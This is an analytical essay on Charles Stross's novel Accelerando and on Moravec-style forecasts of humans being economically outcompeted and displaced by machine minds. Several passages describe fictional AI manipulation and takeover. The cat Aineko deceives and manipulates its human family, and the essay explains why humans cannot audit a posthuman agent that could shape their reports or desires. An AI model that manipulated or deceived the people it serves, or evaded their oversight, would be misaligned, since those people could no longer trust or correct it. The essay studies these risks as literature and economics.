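# Economics 2.0 and the Vile Offspring: Accelerando's story of humans being out-competed

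## The novel and the idea of humans losing an economic competition

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) is a science fiction novel that follows three generations of one family, the Macxes, through the twenty-first century as machines become far more intelligent than people. Late in the century, minds descended from human software and human companies run an economy that no human can take part in, and they have taken whole planets apart to build computers. The humans lose a competition, first for work and money and eventually for the land they live on, without anyone declaring war on them. Futurists had described similar outcomes before Stross, and economists and AI researchers have argued about them since.

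The book began as nine stories in the magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*, from "Lobsters" in June 2001 to "Survivor" in December 2004. Ace Books published them together as a novel in July 2005, and Stross also released a free electronic edition. The novel won the Locus Award the following year. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Stross, Charles* calls it the genre's fullest attempt yet to depict what a Singularity would do to human life. The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence becomes too advanced for humans to foresee what comes next, an idea associated with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.

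Many readers thought the novel was cheerful, which annoys Stross. Posting as cstross on the forum Hacker News in May 2026, he said he wrote "Lobsters" in 1998 and insisted that the book is not techno-optimistic, since by the end "our entire species is extinct" and survives only as simulations or memories. The plot allows a milder reading, because Manfred Macx, the hero of the first chapter, is still around in the last one, though whether he has survived depends on whether a copy of a person counts as that person.

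### The Macx family and the novel's timeline

Manfred is a "venture altruist" who thinks up business ideas and gives them away. The people he makes rich pay for his hotel and travel, so he has little use for money. In Amsterdam he takes a call from what seems to be a Russian AI that wants to defect, but the callers are uploaded lobsters. An upload is a mind copied and run as software. In the novel, researchers upload lobsters first, copying one neuron at a time, and humans later. Manfred arranges for the lobsters to work aboard an automated space factory, and the deal sets a legal precedent for the rights of software minds.

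His daughter Amber escapes her mother Pamela, a bounty hunter for the US tax service, by joining a mining expedition to Jupiter, where she sets up a small state of her own. A copy of Amber then leaves for an alien communications router three light-years away. Her starship is the size of a Coke can and carries only a computer running about sixty uploads. The Amber who stays behind has a son, Sirhan, and dies. When the travelling copy gets home, she meets Sirhan as an adult and finds large debts and a solar system run by strangers. The family's robot cat, Aineko, has meanwhile become cleverer than any of them.

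Stross tells the larger story in short bulletins between scenes, measuring computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per gram of matter in the solar system. In the 2030s, artificial processors already do ten thousand times as much computing as all human brains together, and their number doubles about every eight months. By the 2040s, the average has reached a thousand MIPS per gram, but it stops rising because nearly all the solar system's matter is out of reach beneath planetary crusts. Getting much more computing would require dismantling a planet, and a scramble for the asteroids is under way.

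Humans are not poor at this stage. Rich countries treat genius, good looks and long life as basic rights, and the losers in the bulletin are insurers, who had bet that people would keep falling ill and dying. In the 2050s, companies become self-aware and displace humans from the top of the economy. Mercury and Venus are broken up and turned into a swarm of computers around the sun. The swarm is made of what the novel calls computronium, matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. It is the beginning of a Matrioshka brain, a set of computer shells nested around a star like Russian dolls that uses nearly all the star's light.

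By the 2070s the minds living there, whom the remaining humans call the Vile Offspring, allocate resources through Economics 2.0, a system of their own that humans cannot use. The humans have fled to Saturn. So in Stross's chronology, machine computing overtakes human thought decades before anyone has to flee, and it does so through companies that make their own decisions without human managers or owners in control.

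### Hans Moravec's forecast

Much of this was in print before Stross began. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whom the novel mentions by name, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued in evolutionary terms that human culture, which once depended on genes and brains, is increasingly stored in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can go on without people, and human DNA will be "out of a job".

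Moravec did not regard this as a disaster. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of his later book *Robot* (1999), he calls the machines "mind children" and recommends that humans bow out when they can no longer contribute, after a comfortable retirement. He had worked out the economics of that retirement in an essay, *The Age of Robots* (1993), and reused the title and much of the text for a chapter of *Robot*.

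Moravec expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040, and thought they would displace so much labour that sharing out the remaining work would cut the working day to almost nothing. He argued that people could not sustain themselves by entertaining and serving one another, because the money service workers spend on food ultimately comes from customers employed in farming and manufacturing. As robots that don't buy services replaced those customers, less of that money would reach everyone else. At the extreme, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford.

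Moravec himself saw the gap in this, since not everyone who draws income from a factory works in it. Shareholders collect dividends however few people the factory employs, and under present law a firm can replace its workers but cannot replace its owners unless they sell. Without intervention, society would come to resemble feudalism, with robots as the serfs, shares in place of land, and most people scraping a living by serving the owners. He thought a democratic majority would vote that down. He reports one proposed remedy from James Albus, an automation specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, which was to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industry. Moravec preferred to tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that the state would pension off workers displaced by automation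 in steadily younger age brackets, until the retirement age fell to birth.

Moravec's scheme then depends on the companies paying their taxes. They make most of their money from human customers and hand much of it over to governments that human voters control. He proposed writing the law into their software, so that a company would not want to cheat. In *Superhumanism* (1995), Charles Platt objected that rules against breaking the rules made a shaky foundation, and Moravec agreed: "It is unstable." Stross jokes about the same subject in "Lobsters". The successor companies of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal departments, and they create, float and swap subsidiaries so fast that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company it names no longer exists, though the same staff are still at the same desks in Mumbai. Moravec would answer that a properly built company would never want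 to do this, but then the builders have to get the software right before the companies can outwit the tax authorities.

Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. He thought high taxes and dangerous research would push companies' operations into space. Sooner or later, he told Platt, a parent company would go bankrupt and leave its research division out there with no supervisor, as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These divisions would not need human customers or permission, and nothing would stop them from rewriting the laws built into them. They would turn the available matter into machines and use all the available sunlight to run them. *Pigs in Cyberspace*, another of his essays, explains why. Once the frontier fills up, success depends on making ever more refined use of the matter and space one already holds, which is the reasoning behind computronium.

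Whoever falls behind in that contest gets eaten, and Moravec thought this might be routine for humans who stay too long on Earth. Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, copied out the relevant pages of *Robot* for a mailing list, including the admission that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever". Moravec also expected the machines to re-create their human ancestors in simulation, out of historical interest, much as software in *Accelerando* builds resimulated people to match the records of the dead.

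The two writers differ most over timing. Moravec put the golden retirement around 2050 and the wild ecology in space at 2100 or later. Stross has the companies take over in the same decade that Moravec expected the pensions to begin. Neither set of dates deserves much weight. Moravec told Platt in 1995 that unemployment in Europe stood at about 15 per cent and would essentially never come down again, but by the early 2020s the European Union's rate was near 6 per cent. The mechanism he describes could still be right, but he was mistaken in thinking he could already see it working.

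### Four terms from economics

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose a robot can bake 20 loaves or build 10 chairs in an hour, while a person can bake 4 loaves or build 1 chair. The robot gives up 2 loaves for each chair it builds, and the person gives up 4. If they trade at 3 loaves a chair, the person gets a chair for 3 loaves instead of 4, and the robot's owner gets 3 loaves for time in which the robot could have baked 2. So the person always has something worth selling. But an hour of the person's baking still brings in only 4 loaves, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that this is enough to live on.

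The subsistence wage is the pay that is just enough to live on. If food, fuel and a bed cost a labourer $10 a day, that is the subsistence wage, and a labourer paid $9 will eventually starve or leave. An upload's subsistence wage is the price of the electricity and hardware it runs on.

Capital income is what people receive for owning productive things rather than for working. Someone with 100 shares in a robot factory that pays $50 a share each year gets $5,000 a year whether or not they work.

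In economics, rent is income from owning something that nobody can make more of, especially land. Suppose a market gardener pays $300 a year for a field, and a robot company offers $900 to cover it with solar panels. The owner gains $600 a year without doing anything, and the gardener has to leave.

That example bears on the best-known passage of *Robot*, which Bill Joy made famous by quoting it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec writes there that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until the price was "beyond human reach", and people unable to afford the necessities of life would die out. But if humans own the land and the sunlight when the bidding starts, the same bids make them rich for as long as they can keep what they own. The passage describes what happens to people who own nothing and get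 no government support. Moravec partly concedes this in the next paragraph, where he says that taxation could keep humans in style "perhaps for a long while".

### Four things that humans could lose

The claim that machines "out-compete" humans can mean that humans lose their wages, their property, their political influence, or the matter and energy they need to stay alive. Humans could suffer one of these losses without the others, but forecasters often move from one to another as if they always happened together.

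Most people think of this loss as a loss of wages. Machines do the work for less than a person can live on, and employers stop hiring people. James Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, a review of *Robot*, expected this to leave the vast majority of workers "unemployable at any wage" within forty years. The arithmetic of the loaves and chairs shows that this is too strong, unless employing a human has costs beyond the wage. It would be easier to defend the claim that most workers will be unemployable at a living wage. Losing wages doesn't have to mean poverty, either. Moravec's model for retired humanity was the Gulf states, where foreign workers did the labour and citizens lived well on oil money.

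Those citizens live on income from property, or on support from a state that owns some. Humans lose property when they sell it, when someone cheats them out of it, or when they keep the title but lose control of the property itself. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) described Moravec's automated corporations as "owned only nominally by people", and a nominal owner has little power if the management stops paying dividends. Amber's homecoming debts are an example of humans losing property.

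Political influence lets people without wages or property claim a share anyway. Moravec thought the vote would be one of very few advantages left to humans, and that voters' main job would be guarding their pensions. He also predicted that companies competing for customers would understand human minds well enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". He did not seem to notice that voters who could be steered this way would struggle to guard anything. People can also lose influence without anyone steering them. Joy quotes a passage on this by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". He thought this would happen without people handing power to the machines or the machines seizing it.

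Losing matter and energy is the only one of the four that kills directly. It can happen through prices, as in the passage Joy quoted, or through seizure, as when a stronger neighbour dismantles the planet one lives on. Shares protect their owner from seizure only as far as courts and police enforce the owner's rights. Moravec's example is the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. The example is a poor guide to what would first happen to humans, because marsupials had no wages to lose, owned no shares in the newcomers and could not tax them. It fits much better once people have lost their property and votes.

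## How Economics 2.0 works and why humans cannot join it

In *Accelerando*, Stross describes Economics 2.0 piecemeal over three chapters, through bulletins, a leaflet for refugees and characters who have their own reasons for describing it as they do. Amber's son Sirhan says the most about it, while trying to sell his relatives a business plan, and some of the information comes from the family's cat. Together, these sources still describe a fairly consistent system, and most of its parts have counterparts in real economics or computer science.

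### Allocation by calculation

In the bulletin for the 2070s, capitalism has collapsed because of "superior deterministic resource allocation algorithms". These are procedures for deciding who gets what, such as which factory gets the steel or which program gets the computer. "Deterministic" means that the same inputs always give the same answer. Capitalism relies on a good deal of guesswork. Ten people might open restaurants and six go broke before anyone knows which ones the town wants, whereas under Economics 2.0 an algorithm would calculate in advance which four to open.

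Stross explains in a later passage why the algorithms win. Companies and group minds that adopt the system trade with "no local minima to hamper them". The term comes from the mathematics of optimisation. A hiker in fog who looks for the lowest point by only walking downhill will stop in the first hollow, a local minimum, even if a deep valley lies beyond the next ridge. Firms get stuck in the same way. Suppose a battery maker and a car maker would each earn $10 million more a year if both switched to a new plug, but either would lose $5 million by switching alone. Neither switches, and eventually a start-up that makes both products may drive them out of business, though many other start-ups will fail in the attempt. Stross writes that companies under the new system do not need to "spawn and reap" start-ups like this. In the plug example, they would find the joint switch by computation and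 make it the same day.

The trading system's full name is the Accelerated Salesman Infrastructure. This looks like a joke about the travelling salesman problem, a standard computer science puzzle about finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion possible trips, and always driving to the nearest unvisited city usually makes the trip longer than necessary.

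The system spreads through network externalities, the benefits that each new user brings to existing users. Ten telephones, for example, allow 45 different pairs of people to talk, and twenty allow 190. The same effect hurts anyone who stays outside. As a firm's customers and suppliers switch, it has fewer partners left under the old rules (Economics 1.0, in the novel's terms), and those who remain are probably the ones with the least to offer. A latecomer also arrives after the early members have made the best deals with one another.

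### Money made of new ideas

Sirhan says that money in the new economy is "quantized originality", by which he means whatever allows one thinking being to outmanoeuvre another. Something quantized comes in separate, countable units, as cash comes in cents. A new move in a well-known chess opening works somewhat like this money. It is valuable before an important match but worth very little once everyone has seen it. The money is a poor store of value because it loses its worth as other traders catch up. Because "Obsolete food is stale food", Sirhan doubts that the companies hunting his mother would pay much for human brains.

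Aineko, the cat, complains to Sirhan about a different feature, which is that Economics 2.0 replaces ordinary money and options with an elaborate database of what the traders want and how they value their own experiences. Ordinary money is one step removed from goods, since a $10 note stands for whatever $10 will buy. An option, a right to buy something later at a fixed price, is at least two steps removed. Aineko's description fits the earlier one if the chess move is a fair comparison. The move's value depends on who already knows it, who is about to play whom and how badly they want to win. It therefore has no single price, and a contract to sell it would have to refer to what the traders know and want.

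The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge an idea without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Real markets work around this problem with patents, confidentiality agreements and reputation. In the novel's last chapter, the cat Aineko has received a message from across the universe and suspects a trap. It wants to run a copy of Manfred in a sealed simulation with the message, take a single yes or no from the copy, and destroy the simulation. Traders who could do this routinely could inspect one another's secrets without learning them.

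Stross does not make that connection himself, but it would help explain why people do badly in such a market. Manfred objects that the cat is condemning a version of him to death, and a trader who felt that way about every copy could hardly examine the goods.

### The uploads who expected a boom

Over dinner at his museum in a floating city on Saturn, Sirhan tells the story of the first people who tried to join Economics 2.0. They had uploaded themselves expecting to get rich, with some reason, since an upload can run faster than a living brain and can copy itself. Suppose an uploaded accountant earns $100 an hour and the computer time to run her costs $2. Each copy she makes brings in another $98 an hour, as long as there are enough customers. According to Sirhan, the uploads found that they could expand in direct proportion to the computronium available, which let them take on simple but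 enormous tasks.

But every other accountant can do the same, so the copies compete and the fee falls towards $2. An accountant's copies also have the same skills and mostly the same ideas. A thousand of them can read a thousand contracts in an afternoon, but none is likely to notice something the original would have missed. In an economy whose money is originality, the thousandth copy is therefore much less useful than the first. Sirhan says that the uploads' labour became a "permanently deflating commodity" once they passed this point. Comparative advantage implies that they could still find something to sell, but not that it would cover the $2.

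He attributes the shortage of originality to evolution. Humans adapt better than almost any other animal, but in a stable environment an animal does best by sticking to what worked for its parents. Human brains therefore do not produce new ideas nearly as fast as the new economy requires.

Sirhan tells his guests that under capitalism, people with obsolete skills are supposed to invest wisely while they are still earning and perhaps retrain. But an unmodified human can't understand how to invest in Economics 2.0, and he rejects retraining too, saying "You can't retrain as a seagull". An accountant who loses her job to software can become a nurse because she already has the kind of mind that nurses have, but no course of study would give an upload the kind of mind that Economics 2.0 requires.

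Sirhan plans to get around this by building simulated worlds that run faster than real time, where copies of his customers can spend years learning different trades. Each customer would compare the results with what the market wanted and choose which version to run in the real world. This might work better than ordinary training, but it would only search through careers that a human mind can have, and those don't include a role in Economics 2.0.

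In the longer term, Sirhan hopes to archive as much human experience as he can and trade it with the more advanced minds. This looks like a bad investment, because his customers could make their own supply. According to a later bulletin, the computers in the asteroid belt are so dense that a gram of them can simulate, in a few minutes, every life a given person might have lived.

### What the upgrades do to a person

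The other way to join is to change the mind itself. Sirhan says that someone who adds enough extensions to take full advantage of Economics 2.0 becomes a "journal file of bid/request transactions between various agents" rather than a continuous stream of experience. An agent here is a program that acts on its own.

Stross describes only the beginning and end of this process, but the middle is easy to imagine. A trader installs a program to set her prices because she is too slow to do it herself. She adds others to decide what she should learn, whom she should meet and which memories should get computer time, and the programs bid against one another for her resources. At first she reads their reports, but that takes time, and a version of her who reads less earns more. Eventually the programs deal only with one another, and what remains of her is a record of the offers they made and accepted.

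Sirhan claims only that a human who takes the full upgrade does not come out of it as a conscious human, though something else may. The leaflet for new arrivals on Saturn likewise warns that nobody can truly take part in Economics 2.0 without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". The minds of the inner solar system may still be conscious. Amber calls the companies that pursue her "fully sentient", and a simulated Pamela in the last chapter describes posthumans as better at consciousness than people are.

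People who settle for less than the full upgrade risk brain disease. The companies send Amber an ultimatum through an animation of a man in a patched space suit, who arrives in an antique Soyuz capsule and slurs so badly that she thinks he is drunk. Sirhan diagnoses Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which he calls a common side effect of shoddy treatments for adapting the brain to Economics 2.0. CJD is a real and fatal illness in which misfolded brain proteins make other proteins misfold, causing rapid dementia. The man cannot be a real patient, because his ship has just braked at ninety times Earth's gravity for nearly half a minute, which would have killed a human pilot, but Sirhan's remark implies that there are many real patients.

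### The bankruptcy of the Ring Imperium

Amber's small state near Jupiter, the Ring Imperium, goes through something similar as a country. It imports brainpower and exports gravitational potential energy, which it takes from the orbit of a small moon. A machine that brakes the moon, so that it sinks towards Jupiter, can capture some of the energy the moon loses. For a moon in the orbit of Amalthea, one of Jupiter's real inner moons, the descent to the cloud tops would release about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or roughly two weeks' electricity for a European household. Each kilogram can make the trip only once, so the exports use up the kingdom's own territory.

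It spends the proceeds on attracting skilled minds, since few live there already. This works as long as everyone uses the same markets, much as a small oil state can live by hiring foreign engineers. Then the inner system's companies switch to Economics 2.0, and Amber and her husband Sadeq are slow to follow. Sadeq, an Islamic scholar, is trying to reconcile the new system with murabaha and mudaraba, two contracts that let Muslims finance a business without charging interest. In a murabaha, a financier buys goods and resells them to the customer at an agreed mark-up. In a mudaraba, one partner supplies the money, the other does the work, and they share the profit. His concern is reasonable when a contract may depend on what the parties desire, but the old economy collapses while he is working on it.

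Suppose a unit of energy used to buy an hour of an engineer's time. Companies on the new system can put the same engineer to more profitable use, so they offer the equivalent of four units. The Imperium now has to lower its moon four times as fast to keep the same staff. It sells its remaining energy to the growing populations of Jupiter's outer moons for barely more than cost. Its one unusual product is the news from Amber's starship, which no longer interests the machines that direct trade. The ship also needs laser power, which the kingdom can hardly afford. Unable to pay for immigrants, Amber and Sadeq have a child, Sirhan, to help populate the kingdom.

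Pamela, Amber's mother, says instead that the cat talked Amber into joining a speculative frenzy, and that the crash brought down the Imperium. If so, a more careful ruler might have saved it. Pamela hates the cat and is furious with her daughter when she says this, so her version deserves some skepticism. But the two accounts are compatible, since speculation could have hastened a bankruptcy that the price of brainpower made likely anyway. The abandoned station sinks into Jupiter, beaming power to its customers until it burns up.

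### Debts that follow a copy

The Amber who stayed at home tries to escape her debts by removing parts of her personality, because the law ties liability to identity. She finally joins a commune and accepts its members' personality in return for a complete break with her past. The only Amber left is the copy on the starship, who departed before any of this happened. She never married Sadeq and has never met Sirhan, who is suing her for nearly twenty years of child support.

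His claim rests on a rule that all versions of a person are jointly and severally liable, which means that a creditor can demand the whole debt from any one of them. The rule stops a debtor from storing a backup, dying bankrupt and coming back solvent. Time dilation makes Amber's position much worse, because she flew near the speed of light and aged less than everyone at home. The payment order runs on her own clock, so it is still in force, although it would have expired by now for the Amber who stayed. The interest runs on the clock at home, where twenty-eight years have passed. Stross gives no rate, but at 10 per cent a year every $100 would have grown to more than $1,400. In theory, Sirhan now owns the starship several times over, and Amber cannot afford to give her crew bodies.

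Self-directed companies have bought the Imperium's business debts. They wait for Amber near Jupiter with warrants and devices to extract the passwords from her head, and when her ship goes to Saturn instead, they follow. Sirhan explains that these bailiffs have absorbed a good deal of human character but are still limited liability companies underneath. They close their accounts every hour, using a system descended from one timed to Sumerian farmers' harvests.

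The debt is partly a pretext. Some companies suspect that Amber knew more about the alien router than she disclosed, because nobody sane would have gambled so much on finding it. One theory is that her cat is the key to hidden bank accounts. The bailiffs give the city five thousand seconds, or about 83 minutes, to surrender everything before they destroy it.

They may well be acting legally. Sirhan says nobody bothers to break the law any more, since it is easier to buy a ready-made legal system and adapt it. He guesses the bailiffs use a cheap one, possibly left over from the Ring Imperium, in which case they are robbing Amber under the laws of her own country. The companies rely on a liability rule, compound interest and a weapon rather than superior trading, and they could have used all three under Economics 1.0. Economics 2.0 helps explain how the Imperium became poor, but Amber's copy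 loses her property because the law lets creditors pursue her and nobody stronger protects her.

### The socialist calculation debate

For most of a century before Stross wrote the novel, economists had been arguing over whether calculation could replace markets. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, began the argument in 1920 by claiming that a socialist state could not plan rationally. The state would own all the machines and factories, so nobody would buy or sell them, and they would have no prices. A planner choosing between a tunnel through a mountain and a longer road around it would know how much steel and labour each needed, but could not tell which was more wasteful.

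The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find the prices by trial and error. A board would announce prices, tell managers to keep costs down, and then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967 after his death, he added that a computer could now solve the equations directly. He thought of the market as a pre-electronic calculating device.

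Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, thought that collecting the numbers to put into the equations was harder than solving them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no planner could collect them. A shipping agent knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine can take another job. Such knowledge changes by the hour, and people often could not write it down. Prices still reflect it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and users all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

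In "Troubadour", the novel's second chapter, Manfred sides with Lange. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021) describes his scheme, which he devises with the Italian Communist Party in mind. It turns the planners' work over to a network of companies without staff and connects to foreign markets so that the planned economy can trade with capitalist ones. Manfred already has a web of such companies. When a lawyer telephones to ask who runs one of them, Manfred answers that its president, secretary and chair are all other companies, which own its shares in equal parts and have regulations written in Python.

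This is a better reply to Mises than Lange's board, because the companies could buy machines from one another at real prices. It doesn't answer Hayek's objection, because faster arithmetic does not get the shipping agent's knowledge into the computer. Economics 2.0 might answer it, because its money includes a record of what the traders want, and most of the traders are software, so another program could in principle read what they know. A shipping program could hand over its entire state, including the kind of hunch about a half-empty steamer that a human agent can't upload. If that is how the system gets around Hayek's objection, it works only for members whose minds other members can read, which would exclude humans even if they were much cleverer.

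Even then the calculation would be harder than Lange expected. Unlike an economy of steelworks and bakeries, which is much simpler than the computer that plans it, this one would be made up of minds as clever as the planning software. The software would have to predict their plans, which would depend on what they expected the software to do.

Marszalski treats Manfred's scheme as more of a thought exercise than a workable rival to global markets. He also sets centrally planned economies aside early in his article, arguing that they have changed little in essence since ancient Egypt. That dismissal seems too quick, because the algorithms that make capitalism obsolete in the 2070s look very much like Manfred's scheme on a larger scale, with companies doing the planning for themselves, without the Communist Party.

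### Whether trade can be optimal

Stross writes that companies on the new system "trade optimally with each other". Economists would usually take this to mean Pareto efficiency, a state in which no change could help anyone without hurting someone else. If two people divide a cake, every division that uses the whole cake is efficient, including one that gives it all to one person. So trade can be optimal in this sense and still leave most people with nothing.

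Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation, no set of rules can bring about every sale that would benefit both, unless an outsider puts in money or someone has to trade unwillingly. Each side gains by misstating its valuation, so some deals fall through. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value a machine at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every figure equally likely. Under the best possible rules, they trade only if the buyer's valuation is at least $25 higher than the seller's. A seller at $50 and a buyer at $60 walk away, although both would have gained from a price of $55.

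The theorem doesn't apply if each side can check what the other really wants. A money built on recorded desires would allow that if the records were honest, but the cat Aineko thinks they can't be relied on and regards every such transaction as untrustworthy. The story supports this view. When a pyramid scheme of alien origin gets loose in Economics 2.0, Aineko predicts a bubble and a crash within twelve hours, because the system is so efficient that it can move resources into a fraud as fast as it moves them to their best use.

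So "optimal" is an exaggeration, but the plot only requires the new system to work better than the markets humans use. Lange's computer would not have needed to be perfect either.

### Hiring an agent

Marszalski remarks that few people can claim to understand the economic systems of their own time. They can still take part in them. Someone who can't read a balance sheet can have a pension because a fund manager can read one. One might therefore expect a human in the novel to hand some money to a posthuman broker and live on the returns.

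The Macxes do something close to this. When they plan their escape from Saturn, Manfred says they will need to travel with someone who understands Economics 2.0 but doesn't want to stay near the Vile Offspring, and he suggests the cat Aineko as their negotiator. This works, at least for a time. Aineko negotiates the founding of the first human settlements around a distant star. Nearly two centuries later, Sirhan lives there in modest comfort and dreads the day Aineko comes back to claim something in return.

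When the cat, Aineko, returns, it tells the family that it has been breeding them like pets for generations. It says it broke up Manfred's marriage to get more work out of him: "A contented Manfred is an idle Manfred." Afterwards Manfred suspects that Aineko chose every word to provoke the reaction it got, but he has no way to find out.

A human who hires a posthuman broker faces what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which the person who hires (the principal) cannot see everything the agent does. Pension savers have the same problem, but they are protected by auditors, courts and rival fund managers, who understand finance about as well as their own manager does. The broker's client would need posthuman auditors, and she could not check their honesty either. The broker would also know her well enough to predict which report would satisfy her. Where contracts depend on the client's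 desires, a dishonest broker could even change what she wants until the results count as a success, which no fund manager can do.

Aineko's plan for the suspicious message shows what adequate supervision would take. The cat lets a copy of Manfred answer only yes or no, so that nothing dangerous gets out with the answer. It also refuses to rescue the copy after a yes, because the hope of rescue would give the copy a reason to lie. Someone who can copy an agent, lock it up and delete it has some grounds for believing its report. Humans can do none of this to Aineko, so even if they hire an agent that can do the job, they cannot tell whether it is cheating them.

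The leaflet on Saturn lists financial contracts with anyone running Economics 2.0 among things that are legal but stupid, along with giving one's bank details to the son of a Nigerian finance minister. Marszalski finds the warning funny but also means to take it seriously. He reads the novel as a dystopia about uncontrolled self-evolution and compares it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom feared that competition among artificial minds might leave no niche for minds like ours, and would do away with much that people enjoy for its own sake, such as humour, love, games and art. In Marszalski's reading, the novel suggests that people should accept some improvements to mind and body but keep out of Economics 2.0.

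Marszalski's reading fits what happens to the uploads, but parts of it are less convincing. He says that energy and computing power are no longer scarce under the new system. If that were so, its members would have no reason to take planets apart for more, or to cross the solar system to collect a debt. He also likens the refuge on Saturn to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Bostrom's singleton could restrain competition because nobody would be outside its control, whereas the humans on Saturn control only their own floating cities. By staying out of Economics 2.0 they avoid the surgery and the bad contracts, but they cannot stop their neighbours from wanting Saturn's matter.

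## How humans are pushed out to Saturn

Humans insult the posthuman minds of the inner solar system by calling them the "Vile Offspring". The leaflet for new arrivals on Saturn uses a politer phrase, "weakly godlike intelligences", with a note for readers from more religious centuries that these minds are not supernatural. The word "offspring" implies that humans are their parents, which not everyone on Saturn accepts. Gianni Vittoria, an old Italian politician in a new young body, says the posthumans were never really human. He thinks they have reached adolescence and want the solar system to themselves "so they can throw a party".

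Humans may also be treating minds that have little in common as one group. According to the bulletin for the 2070s, there are about a thousand nonhuman intelligent species around the sun. A third are posthuman, a third are AIs that organised themselves, and a third are animals with upgraded brains. The narrator says that a decade later, the newest posthumans are less openly hostile to humans than earlier generations were, but much stranger.

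Stross reveals little about what the Vile Offspring want. As the SF Encyclopedia points out, his characters watch the remaking of the solar system from outside, so he doesn't have to depict minds that are by definition beyond human understanding. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a LessWrong post that treats the novel as a rough forecast, adds that readers never learn whether the Offspring are conscious. Amber can only guess that they may have forgotten humans exist, or may be sending a message that humans are too stupid to decode. Rita, a historian who works for her, compares the problem to people talking to tapeworms.

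The narrator compares humans to a tapeworm, which has about a thousand neurons and depends on a gut it can't understand. The host doesn't consciously control most of what its gut does either, and its immune system can attack a parasite without the host noticing. The Offspring might harm humans in the same way, without any mind having decided to. One of their motives is fairly clear, though. In "Nightfall", the narrator explains that the minds around the sun want matter to turn into computers, and that people make poor use of the silicon and rare elements on Earth.

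### The planets and Earth

By the 2080s Mars, Ceres and the asteroids are gone, like Mercury and Venus before them, and the Moon is a smooth silver ball. The narrator puts the mass used so far at barely one per cent of the solar system's mass, excluding the sun. Even that is too high, because the four rocky planets together hold less than half a per cent of the planets' mass. Nearly all the rest is in the giant planets, from Jupiter outwards.

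Earth lasts longer than its neighbouring planets, "like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". But the unfinished Matrioshka brain darkens its sky, and plants are dying for lack of short-wavelength light. Elevators around the equator lift material into orbit and fling it towards the human settlements of the outer solar system, which the narrator calls "wildlife preserves". Somebody has scanned all of Brussels and rebuilt it on Saturn, next to the Boston Museum of Science. The rest of Earth's surface will follow, and then the Offspring will core the planet, which is wreckage by the last chapter.

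In the novel's eighth chapter, "Elector", most people have not reached Saturn. Manfred says about six million live there, and the narrator reports that most humans with bodies are still on Earth.

### Why the Offspring leave Saturn alone

Dismantling a planet means lifting all of its mass out of its own gravity. If the Offspring used all the sun's light for this, Earth would take about a week, Saturn nearly twenty years and Jupiter about 170. But they want the light for thinking. If they used one per cent of it for dismantling, Earth would take about two years and Saturn almost two thousand, which fits the narrator's estimate of thousands of years for the gas giants.

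Saturn's material is also less useful, since it is mostly hydrogen and helium. Sunlight there is about ninety times weaker than on Earth. A signal from the inner system takes roughly eighty minutes to arrive, so a trader on Saturn would wait well over two hours for a price. In this economy, even the bailiffs close their accounts every hour. Humans can live on Saturn because nobody richer has much use for it yet, just as people driven off good farmland have often survived in deserts and mountains.

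It isn't clear how long this will last. The narrator describes the planet's jubilee as lasting almost twenty Saturnian years, or nearly six centuries, before "the Demolition". Amber, who is running for office on a promise to leave, gives the humans a billion seconds at most, or about 32 years.

### Free houses and monster trucks

The people of Saturn live on the floors of hydrogen balloons the size of continents, and by any earlier human standard they are rich. According to the leaflet, food, water, air, power, housing, plain clothes and monster trucks are free. Most diseases are curable, and a murder victim gets a new body at the killer's expense. New arrivals probably have no marketable skills, but guilds and trusts offer them training or loans.

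The same leaflet describes this society as a "poverty-stricken backwater" compared with its neighbours. Both descriptions can be true. A pensioner today has better medicine than any medieval king had, but she still can't outbid a property developer for the house she rents. In the same way, the refugees can have enough to live comfortably, but their safety depends on how their wealth compares with that of whoever might want Saturn.

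The refugees' laws reflect what they think went wrong. Saturn allows almost anything between consenting adults of any species, including violence, but it forbids limited liability companies, the kind of organisation that displaced them. The leaflet's only explanation is a cross-reference to the entry on the singularity. Yet the refugees have handed much of their government to a mind they can't supervise. The city's executive is Aineko, the family's cat, which is itself one of the weakly godlike intelligences. It replaced systems designed by humans, which did the job worse.

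### The resimulated

By the time of the election, most new arrivals at Saturn are resimulated people who have never lived anywhere else. The Offspring build each one to match the records of someone long dead. Their software starts from the dead person's writings and a genome estimated from living descendants, then adjusts a simulated mind until it would produce the same writings. Rita has to process one of them, a nervous pulp author called Howard from Rhode Island, who is evidently H. P. Lovecraft. The method would have plenty of material for him, but it has to guess at whatever a person never wrote down, and resimulated people have suspicious gaps in their memories.

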